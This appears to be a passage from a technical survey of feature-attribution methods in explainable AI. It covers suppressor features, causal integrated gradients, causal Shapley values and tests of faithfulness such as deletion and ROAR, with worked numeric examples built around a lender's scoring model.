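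Their small example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best model takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), using x₃ as a suppressor to cancel the noise d in the other two features. If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient of the product is (1, 2, 1), so x₃ scores as high as x₁. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, PatternLocal reduced the suppressor's score almost to zero.

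Gjølbye and colleagues also offer a proof that the score is exactly zero, but it uses the covariances of the whole dataset instead of the weighted ones. In a small round neighbourhood, features are almost uncorrelated, so the local pattern approaches the plain gradient. In the example of the two brain channels, with variances of 1 for signal and heartbeat and a Gaussian neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 1, PatternLocal gives 0.67 to the first channel and −0.33 to the heartbeat. Removing the suppressor's credit requires a fairly wide neighbourhood, which makes the explanation less local.

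The example also shows a problem with using association to test importance. The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with it. The rule in Wilming and colleagues' benchmark would class all three features as unimportant, although together they determine the label. In their 2023 paper, they acknowledge that interactions need a better definition.

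The larger test in Gjølbye and colleagues' paper used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 images of Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise makes nearby pixels correlated, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. The researchers tuned every method's settings on separate images, and PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods in this test.

Another possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whitening, which replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of variance 1. For the lender's model at a correlation of 0.5, the result depends on which mixtures we choose. If the new features stay as close as possible to the old ones, the weights are 1.67 for the new income feature and −0.45 for the new debt feature, so debt still gets credit. If we keep debt unchanged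 and replace income with the part of it that debt does not predict, the weights are 1.73 and 0. If we instead keep income and replace debt in the same way, they are 1.5 and −0.87.

*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores features by how consistently they vary with the output, a measure closely related to covariance. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that the visual prominence of a feature, such as a watermark or a sharp edge, affects explanations more than its relevance to the task does. A watermark that overlaps the object can be a suppressor if the model subtracts it from the object.

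### What a score of zero can hide

A model that subtracts the heartbeat uses the heartbeat channel. Suppose the heartbeat has four times the variance of the brain signal, and the second sensor comes loose and records zero. The output changes from s to s + d, and its correlation with the signal falls from 1 to 0.45. An engineer could tell that the model depends on this sensor from its gradient of −1, but not from its pattern value of zero.

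Filtering out noise requires weights on suppressors, so Haufe and colleagues do not treat these weights as a fault in the model. They recommend different quantities for different tasks. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal comes from, so the pattern is the safer guide. Someone building a device that a paralysed patient controls by brain activity needs accurate weights.

Patterns are also useful to the engineer when the noise changes but the signal still reaches the sensors in the same way. The best weights change but the pattern doesn't, so the engineer can calculate new weights, up to scale, by multiplying the old pattern by the inverse of the new covariance matrix. Haufe and colleagues report that weights often differ considerably even between recordings of the same person in the same session, while patterns remain fairly stable.

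This stability is a drawback when the question is about one particular model, because patterns, like conditional Shapley values, are the same for any two models that agree on all real inputs.

### Use, association and effect

*Null importance* separates these questions by defining what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant in each sense:

- Functional: the model's output does not depend on the feature.
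- Marginal: the feature is statistically independent of the outcome.
- Conditional: the feature is independent of the outcome once we know all the other features.
- Risk-based: removing the feature does not increase the lowest error that a given class of models can achieve.
- Causal: setting the feature to a different value does not change the distribution of the outcome.

The heartbeat channel is irrelevant in the marginal and causal senses but relevant in the other three. In one of the paper's simulations, some features are noisy copies of informative ones, and the model uses only the originals. These copies are nearly the opposite of suppressors.

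| Question | Suppressor | Unused noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's output depend on it? | Yes | No |
| Is it associated with the outcome? | No | Yes |
| Does it add information to the other features? | Yes | No |
| Does removing it increase the lowest possible error? | Yes | No |
| Does changing it change the outcome? | No | No |

*Null importance* classifies saliency maps and integrated gradients as methods for the functional question. A non-zero score from either shows that the model uses the feature, but not that the feature is associated with the outcome or affects it. A score of zero is weaker evidence, because the function may be flat at that point or positive and negative derivatives may cancel along the path.

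Confusing these questions can lead to bad advice. If debt is a suppressor, paying off a loan raises the applicant's score but need not change the outcome the score was supposed to predict. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes this point about counterfactual explanations in general. It also warns that credit for a protected attribute such as sex does not prove that a model discriminates, because the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features.

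Wilming and colleagues' benchmark paper gives a medical example. A blood marker rises with a disease. Men and women get the disease equally often, but their normal levels of the marker differ, so an accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex has a large score might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

Removing sex from the model to make it fairer would also make it less fair by one common measure, demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. A model that uses only the marker gives higher predictions to the sex with the higher normal level, while the model that subtracts the sex-specific level can satisfy demographic parity. But the partial derivative for sex is zero only in the model that ignores sex.

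## How can an attribution let the other inputs respond?

A partial derivative leaves out the effects a feature has through other features. To include these effects, we need a rule for how the other features respond when one changes. The rule can come from the joint distribution of the data or from knowledge of what causes what, and the choice can change both the size and the sign of the attribution.

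### A rule from the joint distribution

Lamboni's equations for two normal features, such as income and debt, extend to more features and to other joint distributions. Differentiating the equations for one feature shows how fast each of the others changes with it, and these rates make up one column of a matrix J, the dependent Jacobian. The dependent partial derivatives are

Jᵀ∇f,

where ∇f is the gradient and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry adds up the partial derivatives of all the features, weighted by how fast each feature moves when the chosen one does. For the lender's model at a correlation of 0.8, this gives the total derivatives, 1.2 and 0.6.

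Features can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Lamboni takes three independent normal features and keeps only the cases in which x₁² + x₂² + x₃² is at most a constant c. The features remain uncorrelated but are no longer independent, because a large x₁ limits how large the other two can be. When x₁ changes, x₂ changes at the rate −x₁x₂/(c − x₁²). Suppose the model is the sum of squares, c is 4 and the case is (1, 1, 1). The partial derivative for x₁ is 2. As x₁ increases, the other two features each shrink at the rate 1/3. Each lowers the derivative by 2/3, so the dependent derivative is 2/3. As c grows, the restriction matters less and the dependent derivative approaches 2.

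With three or more features, the equations are unique only after someone fixes the order in which the other features enter and the distribution of the random parts. The word "gradient" can also cause confusion, because Lamboni reserves it for a different vector, the partial derivatives multiplied by the inverse of JᵀJ. For the lender, this vector is about (37.7, −37.3). It gives the direction of steepest increase under a distance measure built from J. Its entries are not changes in the score per unit of income or debt, so they would make a misleading saliency map.

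### A climate model that takes a date and a temperature

The climate model in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* is a neural network called cBottle, which generates a state of the atmosphere to match a given date, time of day and map of sea surface temperatures. Let q be a quantity calculated from that atmosphere, such as the sunlight that a patch of the North Atlantic sends back into space. If c is the temperature and τ is the day, the total derivative is

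dq/dc = ∂q/∂c + (∂q/∂τ)(∂τ/∂c).

The network provides both partial derivatives of q, and the second takes almost no extra computation. The rate at which the day changes with temperature can't be obtained from the network, so the study suggests training a separate model for it.

The researchers could check their derivatives without this rate, because historical records contain the actual changes in temperature and date. They multiplied each partial derivative by the recorded change in that input, added the products, and compared the sum with the change in the network's output. Over two months, the typical error for the Atlantic patch was 0.76 watts per square metre. In another test, the estimated effect of Pacific temperatures on the planet's net radiation was 10 to 100 times larger than in an earlier study with physical climate models. The researchers suspect that cBottle relies heavily on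 the date. The partial derivative for temperature would then describe only part of the network's response.

But adding the date term may not answer the question that a climate scientist has in mind. cBottle gets its temperatures by interpolating between monthly averages, so the date determines the temperature, and warming the sea doesn't turn the calendar. The effect of a warmer sea on a given day is ∂q/∂c alone. The formula above describes what happens when the water is warmer because it is a different time of year. The total derivative that follows the direction of cause and effect is the one for the date,

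dq/dτ = ∂q/∂τ + (∂q/∂c)(dc/dτ),

and the interpolation gives its last factor exactly. In the other direction there may not even be a single answer, since a patch of sea passes through the same temperature while warming in spring and while cooling in autumn.

### One correlation, three causal stories

The direction of cause and effect matters for the lender too. If income affects debt, one more unit of income has a total effect of 1.2, made up of a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −0.8 through the extra debt.

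| What produces the correlation of 0.8 | Effect of one more unit of income | Effect of one more unit of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects debt | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 | −1 |
| Debt affects income | 2 | −1 + 1.6 = 0.6 |
| A hidden common cause, such as age | 2 | −1 |

If age drives both income and debt, raising someone's income doesn't change their age, so it doesn't change their debt either. The partial derivatives are then the causal effects, however strongly income and debt are correlated. None of the causal explanations in the table makes both of Lamboni's numbers, 1.2 and 0.6, causal effects at once.

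In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) build a method on the assumption that inputs never cause one another, so any correlation between them comes from hidden common causes. They think this suits photographs, because painting one patch an odd colour doesn't change the neighbouring pixels. Under this assumption, a partial derivative gives the causal effect of a small change to one input in a single case.

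They want a measure that doesn't depend on the other inputs' values in that case, so they average over them. The average causal effect of setting feature i to the value α is

E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the average of the first term over the whole range of values that the feature can take. If that range is symmetric about zero, the lender's applicant gets 2 for income and −1 for debt. In general these effects don't add up to the output, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues see no reason why causal effects should.

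One criticism of integrated gradients uses the model f = ab with a baseline of (2, 2). The attribution of a is 3.5 at (3, 5) and 51 at (3, 100), which the criticism calls misleading because a has the same value in both. But adding one to a raises the output by 5 when b is 5 and by 100 when b is 100, and someone asking about the second input may want to know this. The average causal effect gives a the same number in both cases, so it summarises the model better than it explains a single output.

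The method takes little compute because it uses first and second derivatives to approximate the network near the average input. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, a further approximation cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

The assumption fails for recurrent networks that feed their outputs back in as later inputs. For these networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set one early input to a chosen value, let the network generate the rest of the sequence, and average the results, so the network determines how the later inputs respond. In recordings of a plane that landed on a slippery runway, the method traced the plane's sideways acceleration to readings from up to seven seconds earlier, which agreed with the official flight data report. However, this test covered only one flight, and the amount of computation grows with the number of training sequences.

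### Dividing each feature's movement

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, deal with inputs that do cause one another. The user supplies a causal graph, which is a set of arrows from causes to effects that never form a loop. The method then splits each feature into two parts,

xᵢ = cᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ) + hᵢ,

where cᵢ is the value that its causes would lead us to expect and hᵢ is the remainder. Both parts change as the features move from the baseline to the input. A feature gets credit for the change in its own remainder and for the changes it causes in other features:

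Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(dhᵢ/dt) dt + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dt) dt

The sum is over all features j that have an arrow from feature i. The first term is the direct attribution, and the rest is the indirect attribution.

The features still move in a straight line, through the same points as in ordinary integrated gradients, although Michiels and colleagues describe the method as routing the path along the causal graph. The method changes only how credit is divided. It can therefore pass credit from one feature to another, which the data-following paths could not do.

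Suppose income causes debt in the lender's example. Income and debt are both 1 higher for the applicant at (1, 1) than for the average applicant at (0, 0). The higher income accounts for 0.8 of the difference in debt, and the other 0.2 does not come from income.

- income: 2 + (−1)(0.8) = 1.2
- debt: (−1)(0.2) = −0.2

If debt causes income, debt gets −1 + (2)(0.8) = 0.6 and income gets (2)(0.2) = 0.4. If the graph has no arrow between them, income gets the ordinary 2 and debt gets −1. If income causes debt, debt gets only −0.2, although its causal effect is −1 per unit, because the applicant owes only 0.2 more than people with that income usually do.

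The user draws the arrows, but the method has to learn the functions cᵢ. Michiels and colleagues learn them with a surrogate, a second model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. The surrogate fits a separate curve for each cause and adds the curves up. Their slopes are the ∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ in the formula. A sum of separate curves can't represent interactions between causes, but any differentiable model could be used instead.

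Completeness holds for any graph and any surrogate, however poor, because the terms are only a regrouping of the same total. In tests with 100 steps along the path, the sum of the attributions differed from the total by at most about 0.2%.

The method intentionally doesn't satisfy the dummy axiom. If the lender's model were −x₂, it would ignore income, but income would still get −0.8, because it causes 0.8 of the applicant's debt. Michiels and colleagues don't recommend the method for debugging a model. An unused feature gets credit only if it influences something that the model uses. Rent, which the lender's model ignores, gets no credit if income causes rent and rent affects neither income nor debt.

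Even a feature that stays the same can get credit. Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) is compared with someone at (0, 1), who has average income and the same debt. The applicant's score is 2 higher. If income causes debt, causal integrated gradients attributes 1.2 of this difference to income and 0.8 to debt, because the debt that income doesn't explain is 0.2 for the applicant and 1 for the other person. The researchers prove the sensitivity axiom only for the direct attribution, which is 2 for income.

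Longer causal chains need a longer formula. Suppose education affects income, income affects debt, and the model uses only debt. The formula above credits income with everything that reaches debt through it, including the part that began with education, and gives education zero. A second version follows effects along two arrows, so education also receives credit. The researchers' software follows effects along at most two arrows.

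### Three experiments

The first test used artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features, random causal graphs and a linear model. Michiels and colleagues defined the correct attribution for a feature as the change in the model's expected output when that feature is moved from its baseline to its actual value and the features it causes respond. They then compared how well each method ranked the features. Causal integrated gradients ranked the root features, which have no causes in the graph, almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well on these features, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse.

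We would expect most of this from the definitions. None of a root feature's movement comes from other features, so its attribution is close to its total effect, as with the 1.2 for income. Attribution and effect differ for other features, as with the −0.2 and −1 for debt, although the method also ranked best when the test included every feature. The saving in time is more informative, because calculations that took hours with causal Shapley values took minutes with this method. From 464 features upwards, the researchers could run the Shapley methods with only 4 random orders and 10 background samples, so part of the remaining gap in accuracy may come from sampling.

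In the second test, they simulated 10,000 developing cells with 2,548 genes each. A network learned to predict how far through the simulation a cell was. The genes that drive the process are transcription factors, which switch other genes on and off, and a good explanation should rank the main ones first. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, causal integrated gradients scored 97.8, more than any of the alternatives. (Conditional and causal Shapley values were too slow to include.)

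Causal integrated gradients used the simulator's own graph, which most of the competing methods lacked, so some advantage was almost guaranteed. Michiels and colleagues therefore looked separately at cells going through each of six transitions. Causal integrated gradients ranked the right transcription factors significantly above other genes in all six. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, did so in two, and ordinary integrated gradients in none. This is good evidence that the method does more than copy the graph, because the graph is the same for every cell and can't by itself produce different rankings for different transitions.

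The third test used real blood cells, some of them exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. A network learned to recognise the exposed cells from the activity of 6,941 genes. The true causal graph is unknown, so the researchers used 11,737 arrows from OmniPath, a database of published interactions, after deleting 399 others to break loops. Causal integrated gradients gave higher ranks to the transcription factors that responded to interferon than the other two methods did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. But the list of responsive factors came from another inferred network, which also relied on curated knowledge about transcription factors, so this test is less independent than the simulation.

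Ordinary integrated gradients was much better than causal integrated gradients at finding differentially expressed genes, whose activity differs between treated and untreated cells. For each of seven cell types, the researchers counted how many of each method's top ten genes were differentially expressed. The average was between 94% and 100% for ordinary integrated gradients and between 34% and 52% for the causal version. They attribute the gap to the causal version ranking genes at the start of the causal chain highly, even though the activity of those genes often changes little. This fits how the method works, because it moves credit from a gene to its causes. Ordinary integrated gradients is therefore the better choice for finding a marker of exposure to interferon, but there is a reason to prefer the causal version when choosing regulators to test in the laboratory.

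### Wrong arrows and hidden causes

Michiels and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the graph by changing a share of the arrows among the genes that drive the process. The table shows the resulting scores in the cell simulation. The score with the correct graph was 97.8.

| Share of arrows affected | Arrows removed | Arrows reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
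| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows in the graph do the most harm. Added arrows do little harm, probably because the two features have no relationship for the surrogate to fit, so it learns a slope near zero. The researchers conclude that the graph need not be exactly right.

That conclusion seems too optimistic for false arrows between correlated features. If age drives both income and debt, and the lender wrongly draws an arrow from income to debt, the surrogate will fit a strong relationship with a slope of 0.8. The attributions will then be 1.2 and −0.2 instead of 2 and −1. Adding age to the graph as a cause of both can correct the mistake if the lender has recorded everyone's age, but a better surrogate won't help if it hasn't.

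Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that a missing cause is the one problem no surrogate can fix. The missing cause's influence goes into the remainder hᵢ, so the method attributes it to the feature itself. In a related test, they deleted one of a feature's two causes from the graph and recalculated the indirect attributions. The median error was 74% of the correct attribution's size when the two causes interacted and 79% when their effects added up, compared with about 29% when the graph was complete.

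### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, had already brought causes into the Shapley value. They define the output when only the features in S are known as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Unlike Janzing and colleagues, who apply this expression to the numbers typed into the model, they apply it to the features in the real world. If income causes debt, setting income to 1 raises the expected debt to 0.8, so v({1}) = 1.2. Setting debt to 1 leaves income at its average, so v({2}) = −1. The Shapley values are

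- income: ½(1.2 − 0) + ½(1 + 1) = 1.6
- debt: ½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1.2) = −0.6

Income's 1.6 consists of a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −0.4. The indirect effect is half of the −0.8 in the causal table because it appears only when income comes first. In the other order, debt already has its final value and can't respond. If debt causes income instead, income gets 1.2 and debt gets −0.2, which by coincidence are the values that causal integrated gradients gives when income causes debt. If a hidden common cause affects both and neither causes the other, income gets 2 and debt gets −1.

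Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature. They compare an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 degrees. Marginal Shapley values give the two predictions the same explanation, whereas causal Shapley values take into account that the season affects the temperature and that 13 degrees is warm for winter but cool for autumn.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020) use causal knowledge differently in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and fill in missing features with the conditional expectation. For the lender's applicant, this gives the same numbers as causal integrated gradients in either direction.

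Heskes and colleagues object that the method passes credit between two features that don't affect each other when a hidden cause drives both. Neither feature has to come first, so the method averages over both orders and returns the conditional Shapley values, 0.8 and 0.2. They also object that the method is sensitive to arrows of zero strength. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match. When the output is 1, each coin gets 1/4. If we add an arrow with no effect from the first coin to the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1/2. Causal integrated gradients doesn't have this problem, because an arrow with a slope of zero transfers no credit.

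It is less clear how much credit a cause should take from its effects. If a model adds two features and the first completely determines the second, causal integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first. Causal Shapley values give the second a quarter, because they include the case where someone sets that feature directly. Heskes and colleagues cite some psychological theories that people average over possible scenarios and others that people mainly blame the root cause. Michiels and colleagues admit that their method may give intermediate features too little credit. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also aims to credit each feature, along both direct and indirect routes, with its exogenous influence, meaning the part that doesn't come from other features.

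### Causal dependence plots

Much of this disagreement disappears if the attributions don't have to sum to a fixed total. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2024) draws a curve for one feature at a time instead of dividing up a prediction. The user supplies a causal model that includes equations as well as a graph. For each value of the chosen feature, the method calculates what every case's other features would have been, runs the predictive model on the results, and averages the outputs. Each case keeps its residuals, the differences between its actual feature values and those the equations predict, so an applicant who owes more than expected for their income still does at a higher income.

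The curve shows the total effect if the other features respond, and the direct effect if they stay at their recorded values. Loftus and colleagues prove that the direct-effect curve is identical to an ordinary partial dependence plot. A partial dependence plot therefore always has a causal meaning for the model's output, though not necessarily for the real outcome.

In their main example, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S. Apart from noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². At P = 1, raising parents' income while holding funding fixed changes the salary at the rate −2. If funding is allowed to respond, its change adds 6, so the total rate is 4. The researchers trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on data from these equations. A plot correctly showed that the forest's output increased with P when funding was fixed, but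 the forest had learned the wrong direct effect, because the true one is negative.

Real data can also produce a reversal. Loftus and colleagues trained a network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of other molecules, using a published causal graph. With the other inputs fixed, the prediction fell as the level of the enzyme PKA rose. Accumulated local effects and SHAP showed the same downward trend. When the molecules that PKA influences could change in response to it, the prediction rose with PKA.

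The causal model can include variables that the predictive model doesn't use. A causal dependence plot could therefore show indirect dependence on sex that gradients can miss, provided someone can specify how sex affects the features the predictive model does use.

### What each method needs

The table gives the results for the lender's applicant under each causal story. The rows for dependent derivatives and causal dependence plots contain rates per unit, and the other rows contain contributions relative to the average.

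| Method | What the user must supply or assume | Income causes debt | Debt causes income | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent partial derivatives | Joint distribution | 1.2, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.6 |
| Average causal effects | No input causes another | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Causal dependence plots (slope) | Causal graph and equations | 1.2, −1 | 2, 0.6 | 2, −1 |
| Causal integrated gradients | Causal graph | 1.2, −0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2, −1 |
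| Causal Shapley values | Causal graph and distributions to sample from | 1.6, −0.6 | 1.2, −0.2 | 2, −1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Causal order and conditional distributions | 1.2, −0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 |

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The number of evaluations for exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature. Sampling random orders reduces this to roughly the square of the number of features for each order. For causal integrated gradients, the computation for each step along the path grows in proportion to the number of features if each has only a few arrows, as in the gene networks, and with the square if most features are linked. Michiels and colleagues point out that Heskes and colleagues tested their method on 7 features, while their own largest dataset had 6,941. Explaining 5,090 cells from that dataset took 3.8 hours, almost half of it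 to train the surrogate. A causal dependence plot needs one model evaluation for every case at every point on the curve, which is practical for a few features but slow for thousands.

The graph is often harder to obtain than the computing time. Heskes and colleagues relax the requirement with chain graphs, in which the user orders groups of features but not the features within each group. Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of curves from several plausible causal models. If the lender doesn't know which of the three causal stories is true, the slope for income lies between 1.2 and 2, so a pay rise should raise the score in all three. The slope for debt lies between −1 and 0.6, so the lender can't tell whether paying off a loan would help the applicant without knowing whether debt affects income.

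## How can faithfulness be tested when inputs are correlated?

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The correct attribution for a real network is unknown, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Most tests change some features and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. When features are correlated, changing only some of them tends to produce inputs unlike the data. If researchers then retrain the network, it can recover the lost information from other features.

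### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test replaces features with a supposedly uninformative value, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each step. A faster fall in the output, and so a smaller area under the curve, counts as better. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Kim and colleagues compared integration paths using DiffID, which combines the two tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes such curves as common practice and optimises the area under them directly, so a high score on the same curves is weak evidence that the resulting explanation is faithful in any other sense.

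Suppose every applicant's debt equals their income, and we delete income for the applicant at (1, 1) by setting it to the average, 0. The new input, (0, 1), matches no applicant. The score falls by 2 under the model 2x₁ − x₂, by 1 under x₁ and by 0.5 under 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, although the three models agree on all real applicants. Each fall correctly describes its own formula. But a trained network may respond erratically to an input unlike any real applicant, and the change in score then reflects both the unusual input and the removal of the income value.

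Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the average colour, a classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

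If any deletion ruins the prediction, the test can hardly distinguish a good ranking from a random one. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found this with a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they filled the deleted patches with black, a random ranking had an area of 0.355 and six saliency methods had areas between 0.346 and 0.358. When they instead used attention masking, which removes a patch from the network's computation, the random ranking had an area of 0.512 and the two best methods had areas of 0.336. The study used one classifier, which was only 57% accurate, and did not include plain gradients or integrated gradients.

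The replacement value also affects which method scores best. For the applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 2, setting income to zero changes the score by 1 and setting debt to zero changes it by 2, so debt matters more, which matches the ranking from gradient times input. Adding 0.5 to income instead changes the score by 1, and adding 0.5 to debt changes it by 0.5, so income matters more, which matches the ranking from the saliency map. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, report that the best method also depends on the replacement for linear models in general. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are among the optimal methods for deletion when features are replaced with zeros, while saliency maps and SmoothGrad are the optimal methods when uniform noise is added.

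Picard and colleagues also compared over 15 methods on a network trained on ImageNet and found that deletion rankings depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, so the test mostly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again. None of the usual replacements solved the problem, because those that removed more information also made the images less realistic.

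### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with grey patches, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. They repeated the training five times for each setting. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after 90% of the pixels were replaced. Lower accuracy indicates that the explanation method was better at identifying informative pixels.

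| Pixels chosen by | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random choice | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |

Plain gradients and integrated gradients both did worse than choosing pixels at random, and integrated gradients did worse than plain gradients on all three datasets. However, Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed values, which put those with large negative derivatives last. When they squared the values first, so that only size counted, both methods did better than random, but only slightly. The well-known result that gradients do worse than random therefore doesn't apply to saliency maps that use absolute values.

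Correlated features create a new difficulty for retraining. Suppose the lender removes income from the data and fits a new model to the old scores, 2x₁ − x₂. At a correlation of 0.8, debt alone explains 20% of the variance in the scores, so removing income loses the other 80%, while removing debt loses 20%. The losses fall to about 8% and 2% at a correlation of 0.99, and both are zero at a correlation of 1, even though the original model and its gradient haven't changed. In this example, the losses rank the features correctly until the correlation reaches 1, but the gap between them shrinks until ordinary variation between training runs could hide it.

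Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last of several redundant features is removed, and they recommend looking for a sudden drop as more features are removed. Such a drop can show that a group of features matters, but not which of them the original network used. They also warn against using ROAR on models that ignore some features, because the retrained model may start using them, but they consider linear models and deep networks safe. The linear model x₁ is a counterexample, because it ignores debt, but if debt equals income, a model retrained without income can use debt and lose no accuracy. Retraining causes variation even when no features are removed, since Caraker and colleagues found that rankings of correlated features can change with the random seed.

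An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining has a similar complication. Only 4 of its 16 features contain the signal, but all 16 share a source of noise. Deleting the other 12 quickly reduced accuracy when the model wasn't retrained, but with retraining, accuracy didn't fall until signal features were deleted too. An accurate linear model uses the 12 features to cancel the shared noise, so they are suppressors, and the original model did depend on them. The deletion test without retraining correctly detected this dependence, although Hooker and colleagues treat its result as an error. ROAR correctly identified which features contained the information.

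The shape of the removed area matters too. If a method removes scattered pixels, a new network can infer them from their neighbours, which it can't do if a whole region is missing. Consistent with this, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR gives blurry maps better scores. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR10 until 70% were gone, while smoothing alone improved another method's ROAR result. Smoothing a map adds no knowledge of the network, so ROAR partly measures redundancy between neighbouring pixels.

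The shape of a removed region can also reveal the class. If a method deletes exactly the pixels of a dog, the new network can learn to recognise the dog-shaped hole. A test called ROAD addresses this problem by filling the hole with estimated pixel values instead of retraining, according to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026).

### Do the largest gradients mark the informative pixels?

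*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, uses a stricter version of ROAR. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest absolute derivatives in each image, and another on only those with the smallest. The score, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. It should be positive if the pixels with larger derivatives are more informative, and about zero if the ranking is random.

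For simple networks, the score was positive at every level when they were trained on photographs of house numbers and close to zero when they were trained on pictures of clothing. For larger networks trained on CIFAR10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever fewer than about 40% of the pixels remained, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. This reversal depended partly on the architecture. With 20% of the pixels kept, three other networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

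Redundant features cause the same problem for DiffROAR as for ROAR. Shah and colleagues point out that if all features carry the same information, no ranking can do better than any other. The lender's data are like this when debt equals income, so even a perfect explanation would score zero.

Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed, uninformative pattern of lines. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks trained on it were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the highlighting of the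 pattern "feature leakage", because the gradient map for one image shows where the digit appears in others.

Whether the map is unfaithful depends on what it is supposed to show. The network has to respond to a digit in either position, so adding digit-like strokes to the pattern could well affect its output, and a gradient should reflect this. But every image in the data has exactly one digit, so adding those strokes would create a kind of image that never occurs. The map is misleading as an account of which pixels determined the prediction. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods also highlighted the pattern, though the evidence for these methods consists of example maps. Adversarial training removed the leakage for all of them.

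### Comparing attributions with changes in the output

Some tests, such as faithfulness correlation, use the attribution values as well as their order. We choose many random groups of features, all of the same size, and replace one group at a time with reference values. For each group, we record the fall in the output and the sum of the group's attributions. The score is the correlation between these two quantities across all groups, and the best possible score is 1.

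The applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 2 shows how much the reference values matter. Integrated gradients, starting from the average applicant, attributes 1 to income and −2 to debt. Replacing only income with its average lowers the score by 1, and replacing only debt with its average raises it by 2. The drops in score are therefore 1 and −2, the same as the attributions, so the correlation between them is 1.

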